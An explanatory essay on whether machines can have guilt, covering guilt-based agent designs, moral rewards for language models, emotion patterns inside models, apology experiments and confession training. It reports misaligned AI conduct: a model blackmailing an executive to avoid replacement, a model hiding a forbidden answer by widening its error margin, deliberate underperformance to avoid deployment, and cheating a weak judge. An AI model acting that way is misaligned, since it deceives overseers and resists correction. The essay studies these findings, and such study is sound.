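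4. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. Once guilt passes a threshold, the robot can no longer use that class. At the maximum, it cannot fire at all, though it can still carry out reconnaissance.

The guilt value never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the system. Arkin and his co-authors adapted their formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

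guilt added = a × (weighted total of the harms − θ)

Here θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important.

The researchers tested the adaptor in a computer simulation. In the scenario, an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun patrols two zones. It bombs an enemy unit in the first zone with no civilian harm predicted, but two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. Each civilian death has a weight of 1, the unexpected level of civilian casualties 50, and the unexpected damage to the building 25. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75. With θ left out, the sum is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. This level of guilt disables the helicopter's bombs. In the second zone it uses a missile, and more civilians die than predicted. Its guilt reaches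 the maximum, which disables all its weapons.

This shows that the adaptor does what its designers intended, but not that it would save more lives than a simpler rule, such as grounding the robot after any unexpected death. Arkin and his co-authors chose the numbers arbitrarily and call the work only a proof of concept. They planned a review after each mission that could turn the causes of the robot's guilt into new prohibitions, but had not built it.

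Two features of the design matter more than the numbers. First, the robot incurs less guilt for the same harm when its mission is more important. A bombing that would add 77 points of guilt on an unimportant mission would add only 38.5 on a very important one. This is an odd thing to build into a device meant to restrain the robot, though people may also feel less guilty about harm done for a good cause. Second, the robot's self-assessment responds only to harm it did not predict. If it predicted ten civilian deaths and caused ten, the comparison would add no guilt, because the design relies on the governor to have evaluated those deaths beforehand. The agents in the evolutionary simulations work almost the opposite way, incurring guilt only for defections they intended.

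### Guilt in the utility function

The adaptor acts only after harm has occurred. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, instead built guilt into the way an agent chooses, so that expected guilt can prevent the wrong. Their agent has an ordinary payoff and also an "ideality" score, which measures how well an outcome fits its moral values. The formulas are:

guilt = ideality of the actual outcome − ideality of the best outcome the agent could have brought about

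utility = payoff + c × guilt

Guilt is zero if the agent did the best it could and negative otherwise. The number c, which is zero or more, is the agent's degree of guilt aversion.

The researchers tried two moral values. The first, based on the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, defines ideality as the sum of both players' payoffs. The second, based on the philosopher John Rawls's ideas, defines it as the payoff of the worse-off player. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

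Suppose the partner cooperates and the agent defects. The payoffs are 3 and 0, which makes a total of 3. If the agent had cooperated, the total would have been 4, so its guilt is −1 and its utility is 3 − c. Cooperating would have given it a utility of 2, so it prefers to cooperate if c is greater than 1. On Rawls's view, the worse-off player gets 0 instead of a possible 2, so guilt is −2 and the agent prefers to cooperate if c is greater than 0.5. The same calculation gives the agent's utility in all four cases:

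| Partner | Agent | Payoff | Utility (Harsanyi) | Utility (Rawls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cooperates** | Defects | 3 | 3 − c | 3 − 2c |
| **Defects** | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | −c |
| **Defects** | Defects | 1 | 1 − c | 1 |

An agent with Harsanyi's values cooperates whatever its partner does if its c is above 1. An agent with Rawls's values never cooperates with a partner it knows will defect, because that would leave one player, the agent itself, with nothing. If it is unsure what its partner will do, it cooperates only when the chance of the partner cooperating is greater than (1 + c) ÷ 3c. This threshold is two-thirds when c is 1 and a half when c is 2, and it never falls below a third, however guilt-averse the agent is.

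In the simulation, each agent had a different c, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The program paired them at random for 5,000 steps, and each agent chose its best response to how often that partner had cooperated. With Harsanyi's values, agents below 1 always defected and agents above 1 always cooperated, so guilt-averse agents got 0 points against partners with little guilt, who got 3. With Rawls's values, the more guilt-averse agents scored higher on average, because they could cooperate with each other without letting defectors exploit them. This resembles social guilt in the evolutionary simulations, where agents feel no guilt towards unrepentant defectors.

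Gaudou and his colleagues conclude that Rawls's values emerge "from an evolutionary point of view". But their agents never copy one another or reproduce, so the simulation shows only who earned more in one fixed population. The researchers also saw no variation across 20 runs, which is strange because, by their formulas, two agents that both happen to defect at their first meeting should keep defecting with each other forever. Some pairs should therefore have behaved differently from run to run.

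### Judging an act with hindsight

This definition of guilt is counterfactual. Once the agent knows its partner's move, it keeps that move fixed and calculates how much better the outcome would have been if it had acted differently. People seem to reason similarly when they think "if only I hadn't".

A counterfactual agent can reach quite different verdicts from the ethical adaptor, which compares the result with a prediction. If an attack unexpectedly kills two civilians but every alternative would have killed more, the adaptor adds guilt, while a counterfactual agent designed to minimise deaths has no reason to. If an attack kills ten civilians, exactly as the robot predicted, when it could have waited an hour and killed nobody, the adaptor's comparison produces no guilt, but the counterfactual agent should register a lot. The counterfactual approach is closer to how most people judge responsibility.

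However, it needs much more information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent can read the alternative outcome from a table with four entries. A robot in a city would have to work out what would have happened if it had waited, including how everyone else would have responded.

Judging actions in hindsight can also give an agent too little guilt or too much. If Maya breaks her promise and then learns that the hospital had cancelled the appointment anyway, an agent that judges only outcomes would feel no guilt in her place, because keeping the promise would not have changed her friend's treatment. Yet as far as Maya knew, she was letting her friend down. A Rawlsian agent that trusts its partner and is exploited, on the other hand, feels "guilty" for having cooperated, as the −c in the table shows. It has wronged nobody except itself, so regret would be a better word.

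Guilt and regret are very close in this model. Gaudou and his co-authors compare their formula with economists' regret theory, and replacing the ideality score with the agent's own payoff would turn guilt into regret. An agent that cooperated with a cooperator would then regret missing the extra point it could have gained by defecting. The model's moral content therefore comes entirely from the ideality score, which the programmer has to supply.

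### Learning not to disappoint

Gaudou's agents learn about their partners, but a formula fixes the agents' own values from the start. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to prefer actions that lead to higher rewards. A designer can therefore add guilt by lowering the reward when the agent treats someone badly.

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for letting another player down. They took the penalty from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory of guilt aversion. To calculate it, the agent must infer what its partner expects, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. The agent therefore estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate.

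The agents play versions of the stag hunt. In one of them, two stag hunters get 40 points each and two hare hunters get 20 each. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. Suppose the agent puts both of its estimates at 50%. It then believes its partner expects the average of 40, 30, 0 and 20, or 22.5 points. If both hunt hares, the partner gets 20, a shortfall of 2.5. The researchers set guilt sensitivity at 200, so this shortfall takes away 500 points, far more than any hunt can provide. The agent would rather hunt the stag even if its partner hunts hares, because the partner then gets 30.

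But if both estimates are 25%, the partner expects only about 19.4 points. Two players who both hunt hare then don't disappoint each other, so, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt cannot help until the players expect more of each other. After 500 steps, Nguyen and colleagues' agents cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that never updated their view of what the partner expected, especially if both players had started out unlikely to cooperate.

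In a harder version, two agents moved around a four-by-four grid and could either reach a moving stag together or catch a hare alone. The researchers compared four kinds of agent: selfish learners, agents that disliked unequal payoffs, guilt-averse agents without the full theory of mind, and guilt-averse agents with it. When the agents started near the hares, the selfish learners soon settled on hares, while the other three kinds learned to cooperate. The guilt-averse agents learned this faster than those that disliked unequal payoffs, and those with the full theory of mind learned it fastest. When the agents started near the stag, these three kinds did about equally well. Guilt also sped up learning in a larger game, where two agents could collect treasure worth 10 points each or attack a beast worth 300.

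Nguyen and colleagues show most of these results in charts and give few figures for the size of the differences. The stag hunt is also an easy test of morality. If the partner hunts the stag, joining in already brings the highest reward, so guilt helps agents coordinate on a good outcome but does not have to overcome a temptation to betray anyone. The agents also do not have to infer who behaved well, because they find out at the end of each round whether each player cooperated.

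A sensitivity of 200 is also hard to connect with anything people feel. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) instead sets the size of the penalty from data on how people feel when their choice harms a partner. It compares agents trained with this human-scaled guilt to agents trained with no guilt, a fixed penalty, or a penalty for the full shortfall. The agents with human-scaled guilt chose more carefully for their partners and came closer to human choices than the other three groups. So a larger penalty may not imitate guilt better.

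### Moral rewards for a language model

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied moral rewards to a language model, after earlier work with simpler learning agents. The model, Gemma2-2b-it, is small, with about two billion parameters. It played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The instructions labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation, so that the model could not just repeat what it had learned about the game in training.

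The researchers trained separate copies of the model for 1,000 episodes, mostly with one of four rewards. Averaged over five runs against an opponent that played tit-for-tat, the results were as follows:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| **Its own points** | To defect |
| **A loss of 3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated** | Almost never to defect on a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
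| **Both players' points added together** | To cooperate |
| **Its own points, with the same loss of 3** | To cooperate about half the time, but avoid defecting on a cooperator |

Defecting gains a player only one point per round, so a loss of 3 more than cancels the gain. Some models trained for 500 episodes on their own points and then for 500 on a moral reward. They did not become as cooperative during training as models that had only moral rewards, but behaved much like them when tested afterwards.

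Tennant and colleagues also tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. They measured "moral regret", the difference between the maximum moral reward a model could have received and what it received. Gaudou's definition of guilt uses much the same subtraction, but here the researchers use the result to grade the model, without giving it to the model. The models trained on the rule against betraying cooperators almost always followed it in the new games. Those trained on the total score cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total.

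The models may have learned something narrower than a moral principle. Their behaviour changed when the researchers kept the old names but swapped their meanings, which suggests they had partly learned to associate particular words with reward. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the new games were too similar to the training game to prove that the lesson generalises.

*Pedagogical Games* tests this with a bigger change of setting. A language model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. But this happened only after public goods games, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and not after two-player reciprocity games. Tennant's training game was a two-player reciprocity game, so success in similar games may be weak evidence of how a model would act elsewhere.

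Moral training can also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit, as happened to the guilt-averse agents with Harsanyi's values. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also have this effect.

### Guilt or just a penalty?

The table compares the four main designs:

| Design | How it detects a wrong | Guilt variable | What it changes |
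|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethical adaptor** | More harm than predicted, or criticism | A running total | Which weapons the robot can use |
| **Gaudou and colleagues** | A better outcome was available | The difference in ideality | The next choice |
| **Nguyen and colleagues** | The partner got less than expected | The shortfall times guilt sensitivity | What the agent learns |
| **Tennant and colleagues** | It defected after the partner cooperated | None, only a loss of reward in training | What the model learns |

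None of these agents does anything for its victim. The adaptor keeps a record of past harm and becomes more cautious, as guilty people do, but a system of penalty points on a driving licence works in much the same way. Tennant and colleagues' design is the clearest case of a penalty for breaking a rule, and they do not claim that it models guilt. After training, the model loses nothing by defecting, and no variable records that it has defected.

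A designer can even leave out the penalty. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates which moves a moral player would make in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and trains the language model GPT-4o to imitate them. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) gives agents in text-based games an "artificial conscience", a second language model that scores how immoral each action is. The score depends on a description of the action, not on the agent's past actions. Both methods might produce good behaviour without guilt.

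Nguyen's agents have a better claim to guilt because their guilt depends on another player's expectations rather than a list of forbidden acts. A test could lower the partner's expectations while keeping the act and the harm the same. A fixed penalty would not change, but guilt aversion would shrink. However, letting people down is only one source of human guilt, so an agent that passes this test may still lack the others.

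A more revealing test would measure what an agent does after a wrong. Suppose we make an agent defect on a cooperative partner, then let it give the partner some of its own points. The partner cannot reward it, and they will never meet again. An agent that has only learned to avoid penalties has no reason to give up points, because the penalty is already in the past. An agent with guilt should give some, and more than an agent that only saw someone else do the same harm. After making amends, it should behave normally again.

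Tennant's model could be given a simpler version of this test, because its instructions include both players' last moves. Its rule depends only on what the opponent did. A model that learned exactly this rule will treat a cooperator it has just betrayed the same as any other cooperator, whereas guilt should make it also take its own betrayal into account.

Some language-model agents do try to make amends. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents that need power can take it from a forbidden grid. The researchers gave them a simulated guilt signal named after the stress hormone cortisol. With this signal, agents that had used the grid apologised, invited the others to a discussion or tried to give them power. Trying to make amends is closer to human guilt than disabling a weapon is. But the agents mentioned their high cortisol when they explained their actions, so they may have been imitating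 a guilty person. Researchers could test this by raising the signal in an agent that has done nothing wrong. If it apologises just as readily, it is responding to the signal rather than to the harm.

An agent can also express guilt in words more easily than it can make a sacrifice, so such tests should measure what it does next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines whether language-model agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate after they apologise.

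Even repair that requires a sacrifice would not be conclusive evidence of guilt if the designers had rewarded it in training, because it would then be another way to earn points. The evidence would be stronger if an agent made amends of a kind it had never practised, to someone who could do nothing for it in return. For many purposes, engineers may not need to go that far. If they only want to stop a program from betraying its partners, a large enough penalty may be enough. Guilt is more useful after the harm is done, because a penalty gives the agent no reason to help the person it has hurt.

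## Do language models show guilt, and do their apologies count?

Language models learn to write by predicting human text, which contains a great many apologies. A chatbot will therefore readily say sorry, whether or not anything else about it resembles guilt. Suppose Maya asks one to book her friend's taxi to the hospital, and it books the wrong day. When she complains, it might do any of four things:

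- describe guilt correctly, for instance by explaining why a person in its place would feel guilty;
- express guilt, by saying how sorry it is;
- represent guilt internally, in the patterns of activity that produce its words;
- change its conduct, by correcting the booking and checking the date next time.

When a person shows one or two of these, we usually infer the rest. That inference is risky with language models, so researchers need to test each separately.

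### Describing guilt and reading it in others

Language models separate emotions more sharply than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how clearly each distinguishes emotions by features of the situation, such as who was responsible and how pleasant it was. For frustration and shame, humans scored 0.59 and eight language models scored between 0.88 and 0.98. Even for guilt and hope, which are hard to confuse, humans scored 0.88 while three of the models scored 1.00. Real feelings overlap, as the guilt and shame questionnaires showed, so a model that separates them this sharply may be reproducing dictionary definitions.

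Models also respond to a partner's displayed emotions. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted partner and showed them a picture of the partner's face after each round. "Cooperative" partners looked joyful after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model, while "competitive" partners did the reverse. The first study used three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), and its analysis also included human players. Cooperation averaged 54.6% with cooperative faces and 43.6% with competitive ones.

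Since each set of faces combined joy and regret, the study can't isolate the effect of regret. The partner's moves also mattered far more than its face. De Melo and colleagues found that the behaviour of newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) depended mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and on emotion only under some conditions. This seems sensible, because a scripted partner can look regretful without giving anything up.

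### Guilt inside the model

A language model produces each word by passing numbers through many layers of calculation. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a particular concept. They can then use a method called steering, in which they strengthen or weaken the pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to look for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They had the model write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, recorded its internal activity as it processed each story, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one pattern for each. The pattern for "guilty" made the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience", "blamed"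 and "shame", so it does not separate guilt from shame very cleanly. The researchers tested the pattern with a message from a user who had gone to a party and forgotten their mother's birthday. It was active even though the message never mentioned guilt.

The guilt in that message was the user's, however. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses much the same patterns whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The patterns also track the emotion most relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting mood. A model can refer back to what it wrote earlier in a conversation, which might partly substitute for a lasting state, but this is far from feeling guilty for decades, as Darin Strauss did.

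Emotion patterns can affect conduct. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him 22% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and fell to zero when they strengthened "calm". These results are for desperation and calm, so we can't infer from them whether a stronger "guilty" pattern would lead a model to apologise or make amends. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, also says the findings do not show whether models feel anything.

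Work on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, comes closer to guilt. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic describes an episode in which the model was searching for login details it was not supposed to have. When researchers strengthened an internal pattern connected with unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped, said the task was unsafe and refused to go on, instead of becoming more reckless. Anthropic suggests that the pattern carries a sense of wrongness, which at high strength sets off a "guilt/refusal circuit".

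The word "guilt" is an interpretation here, and "refusal circuit" would describe the finding just as well. The three emotion patterns most similar to the pattern for risky code were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", and even these had a similarity of only 0.13, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

In another experiment on an earlier version of the same model, patterns for frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while patterns for feeling peaceful and relaxed had the opposite effect. This fits the idea that an unpleasant state can restrain an agent, as anticipatory guilt does in people. But in Sonnet 4.5, calm reduced blackmail and desperation increased it, so unpleasant emotions evidently do not all have the same effect on how models behave.

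A model can also represent an action as wrong and do it anyway. In one case in the system card, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer by accident, submitted it as its own, and widened its margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. Internal patterns connected with cheating were active at the time. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card, mentions a pattern labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that became active while the model proposed to empty some files instead of deleting them. According to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Mythos 5, that model still sometimes acts destructively while its internal activity indicates awareness that it is crossing a line.

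If guilt consists of a judgement, an unpleasant feeling and an urge to repair, these cases contain at most the judgement. The model that found the answer by accident could have said so at once, but it covered up what had happened.

### What models do after apologising

*From Apology to Action*, co-written by The Anh Han, who also worked on the guilt simulations, tests whether models that apologise behave better afterwards. The researchers told a model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended, for example that it had defected on a partner that cooperated. The model decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. The researchers then told it whether its partner, another copy of the same model, had apologised, and it chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The main experiment contained 8,160 of these games.

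GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise, as one would expect from guilt. Mistral Large 3 was much less selective. When it knew only about the latest round, it apologised every time it had exploited its partner and every time its partner had exploited it. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised even after both players had cooperated, but only in the version of the game where mutual cooperation brought the largest penalties.

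The next table covers the games in which a model had supposedly defected on a cooperator and then apologised.

| Model | Cooperated in the next round | Partner cooperated in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% |

When Claude did not apologise in this situation, it cooperated only 41% of the time, so its apologies were informative. An apology from Mistral could be a sign that it was less likely to cooperate. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% of the time if it had not.

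The models' stated reasons were no better a guide to what happened next. Of the games in which a model had defected against a cooperating partner and gave repairing trust as its reason, 74% of Claude's led to mutual cooperation, while about half of Mistral's led to mutual defection. After apologizing, Gemini nearly always cooperated, but its partner, also Gemini, defected more than half the time.

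These figures do not show that apologising caused any of the cooperation, because the models chose for themselves when to apologise. The models also hadn't wronged anybody. The researchers told them that they had, which may be closer to asking people to imagine a wrong than to catching them in one. And since the partner could cooperate in return, a model with no guilt might have had a good strategic reason to make peace.

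In a second experiment, an apologising model could also offer compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini defected on a cooperator and then apologised with compensation, both they and their partners went on to cooperate. This did not happen with Claude and Mistral. The compensation was not much of a sacrifice for any of the models, because the adjusted penalties only informed the next decision and the game ended before they could count towards a final score.

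### Training a model to confess

Owning up is another thing that guilty people often do, and OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, has trained a model to do it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which works as follows:

1. The model answers a request and receives the usual reward, which depends on things like correctness and helpfulness.
2. A further instruction asks it for a confession. The model lists what the answer should have achieved, says whether it did, and mentions any doubts.
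3. A separate program scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the original answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained. They think this makes honesty the easiest way to score well. If an honest attempt at a very hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them, the model will learn to cheat. But if a lie in the confession also works 50% of the time, while an admission that points to the cheating convinces the judge 90% of the time, the model will learn to confess.

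One experiment seems to support this. A model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It could not do this reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which fooled a weak judge that was bad at counting. During training, the model's answers got better at fooling the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

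OpenAI also ran a confession-trained version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, for example, that share would be about 9%.

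According to OpenAI, most of the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. People can't confess to mistakes they haven't noticed either. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and training seemed to make its confessions worse. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the misses on this test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit.

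The method also relies on wrongdoing being easy to demonstrate. A model can point to the fake word counts in a letter. But if it has done something subtly wrong and reports no problem, the judge may find the confession as hard to check as the answer. Barak and his co-authors acknowledge that a model may answer the report's questions honestly without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about.

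This sort of confession resembles guilt in one important way, because the model reports wrongs nobody else has found, but the differences are large. The model confesses only when asked, loses nothing by it, and does not have to apologise, repair any damage or do better next time. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. The company borrowed the idea from the religious confessional, which Pereira and Lopes also discuss, but a Catholic who confesses is supposed to be sorry and to intend not to sin again.

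Leaving out the punishment makes sense because if an admission triggered a loss like the guilt cost γ, training would teach the model to avoid the loss by keeping quiet. The simulated agents do not have this problem, because the program that runs them records every defection. An engineer who wants both honest reports and self-punishment would need a way to find out what the model has done that doesn't depend on its admissions.

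### When saying sorry is free

Sarita Rosenstock, who modelled the evolution of apology with O'Connor, thinks chatbots have a more basic problem. She told Science News that "it's basically free" for a present-day chatbot to say sorry. In her model, apologisers had to give something up, which helped to keep fakers out, but a chatbot could apologise to a million people a day without losing anything. She also said that, as long as nobody can see inside it, an AI with bad aims might pretend to be sorry and then do the same thing again.

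Ordinary chatbots already apologise too easily. *From Apology to Action* cites research in which language models offered superficial apologies, or took back what they had just said, to satisfy a user who complained. If Maya had misread her friend's letter from the hospital and complained that the chatbot had the date wrong, it might well have apologised even though the date was right.

Apologies that require no sacrifice can still be worth something. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, guilt could survive even with such apologies if fake ones failed often enough. Claude's apologies after defecting also required no sacrifice, yet they were associated with more cooperation. The other person needs some way to tell a good apology from a bad one, and a sacrifice is only one way.

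A chatbot's apology could still come with a real cost. Rosenstock asks what could count as a verifiable cost for an AI, other than money from an actual fund. If the company that runs the chatbot refunded Maya's taxi fare, she could check that the money had arrived. The company would bear the loss, so she would learn little about the chatbot. But the refund would give the company a reason to prevent the next mistake, which may matter more to Maya than whether the chatbot is sorry.

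Looking inside the model is the most direct answer to Rosenstock's worry about pretence, because it can reveal things that the text hides. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the pattern for desperation during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated more, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote. Anthropic suggests monitoring such patterns as an early warning of misconduct. Certifying that an apology is sincere would be harder, since the "guilty" pattern also responds to other people's guilt and to guilty characters in stories. Maya also could not inspect the model herself, so she would have to trust the developer, which has an interest in the result.

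The third possibility is a record of what the model does after it apologises. This is probably the best evidence, as it is with people, and a model used by millions builds up a record much faster than any person could. Researchers could publish how often each model repeats a mistake after apologising for it. They would have to start a new record whenever the developer changed the model. A record from ordinary use would be more trustworthy than one from tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a set of audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns that it recognised the situation as a test, mostly without saying so.

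People may trust a machine again before they have any of this evidence. In a study by Kim and Song, which *From Apology to Action* cites, how well an intelligent agent's apology repaired trust depended on how it was presented and where it placed responsibility for the failure. Neither factor makes the agent more reliable, so a company could win back its customers' trust by rewording its chatbot's apologies without fixing the fault.

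Harland and colleagues propose linking an agent's apology to its later conduct. Their agent identifies its own undesirable behaviour, apologises for it, and then adapts to the user's preferences. In Maya's case, the chatbot would detect the wrong date, apologise, and confirm the day with her before booking another taxi. She could see whether it confirmed the day, so she would not need to know whether the apology was sincere.

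## Must a machine feel guilt for its guilt to matter?

If the chatbot books the right taxi from now on, Maya has little practical reason to care whether it felt anything when it apologised. She might still wonder whether she can blame it, or whether its apology was a kind of lie. And if it did suffer over the wrong date, she might think nobody should have built it that way.

### The role and the feeling

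Functional guilt is any state that affects behaviour as guilt does, for example by stopping an agent from repeating a wrong or leading it to repair the harm. Felt guilt is also painful. The two usually occur together in people, but a machine could have functional guilt without feeling anything.

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, a machine has guilt, whatever it is made of, if judging that it has done wrong puts it in a state that makes it confess and make amends. A more modest claim is that such a state is enough for practical purposes, whether or not it is real guilt.

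Pereira and colleagues need only the modest position. They propose to study emotions as strategies in a game, "sans specific embodiment nor subjective quale", or without any particular body or inner experience. This is reasonable in a study of how strategies spread, because agents can respond only to what other agents do or show.

The main objection is that pain is part of what guilt is. Carlsson, in *Self-Blame and Moral Responsibility*, notes that on many accounts self-blame is painful in itself, for instance if blaming oneself simply is feeling guilty. Some philosophers say outright that guilt must be painful to count as guilt. If Maya calmly told her friend "I was wrong, and I'll pay for your taxi" and felt nothing, we would say she had accepted responsibility, but we would hardly say she felt guilty. Likewise, an agent that loses 1.1 points has not suffered.

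The modellers' own writing partly supports this objection. Their 2017 paper uses a dictionary definition of guilt as a feeling and opens with a passage by the writer Alice Munro about how much worse wrongdoers feel if nobody punishes them. Pereira and Lopes explain the value of guilt by the pain it causes, but their agents only lose points, which is not evidence that machines must feel guilt.

In the simulations, losing points does not change an agent's conduct. Repeat offenders and reformers both lose γ points, but only reformers change, because the researchers defined them that way. The size of γ affects only which strategies spread, and the lost points could equally represent a fine or a gift of flowers. Human guilt works differently, since the unpleasant feeling, or the prospect of it, is supposed to change how a person behaves.

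People may need the feeling of guilt because they cannot easily switch it off. If Maya put money in a jar whenever she let somebody down, she could decide to stop, but she can't simply decide to stop feeling guilty. An engineer can get the same effect without any pain by giving the program a penalty it cannot remove.

Felt guilt also has a drawback, because people sometimes avoid finding out whom they have harmed in order to spare themselves the feeling. A program that merely counts harms has no such motive. (A learning agent might acquire one, though, if it loses reward for every harm it detects and discovers that it loses less by not looking.)

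Functional guilt seems to be enough to keep agents cooperative. If guilt is by definition an unpleasant feeling, a machine without feelings can have only a working imitation of it, but that may be all an engineer wants.

### Can a machine deserve blame?

People can feel guilty without being at fault, as Darin Strauss did for decades after the accident. Similarly, a machine could have functional guilt about harm it doesn't deserve blame for. Arkin and Ulam's simulated helicopter, with its ethical adaptor, is an example, since few people would say it deserves to feel bad about the civilians its bomb killed.

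It is harder to say whether guilt could ever be fitting for a machine. A common view is that people deserve to feel guilty only about things that were under their control. A program's designers chose its goals, training and thresholds, so it seems to have less control than Maya. But Maya did not choose her genes or her upbringing, so having control can't require having made oneself. An agent may have enough control if it can recognise a reason against doing something and act on that reason. A counter that goes up by 1 after each defection does not meet that condition, but some future machines might.

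In *Killer robots*, the best-known discussion of blame and machines, Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something we would normally call a war crime. He considers the designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself, and concludes that none of them is a satisfactory answer.

*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes the central passage of Sparrow's argument. Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less properly we can hold its designers or the officer responsible for what it does. But we cannot hold the machine responsible either, because we cannot punish it. A just war requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths, so Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

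Functional guilt does not obviously close this gap. If nothing bad happens to a robot when it loses points, taking points away is not much of a punishment. A robot that could suffer might be punishable, but then an army would be sending something that can suffer into battle, which removes part of the reason for using robots instead of soldiers.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) disagrees with Sparrow. It argues that engineers should want military robots that respond to moral considerations and to human criticism and blame, and that it will someday be possible to build them. Such robots would be blameworthy when they did wrong, and we would have reasons to punish them, partly because punishment would have good effects.

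On this view functional guilt matters a great deal, because a robot that changes its behavior when people blame it does much of what a guilty person does. But punishing the robot may then mean little more than correcting it. Criticism from operators can already raise the adaptor's guilt value and so disable the helicopter's weapons. That is useful, but it would probably not satisfy the families of dead civilians, who may want somebody to answer for the deaths. A machine with functional guilt could be a proper target for blame if the purpose is to improve conduct, but if the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, an agent that cannot be worse off seems unable to receive it.

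### Who gets the blame?

Ordinary people already blame machines, whatever philosophers decide. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts. They varied how much the system decided for itself, and participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

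| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The user chose both the goal and the hacking** | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| **The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking** | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| **The AI chose both** | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI more than its user when the AI had chosen the means itself. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be an important cause of the harm. Adding the developer lowered their causal ratings of the user but not of the AI.

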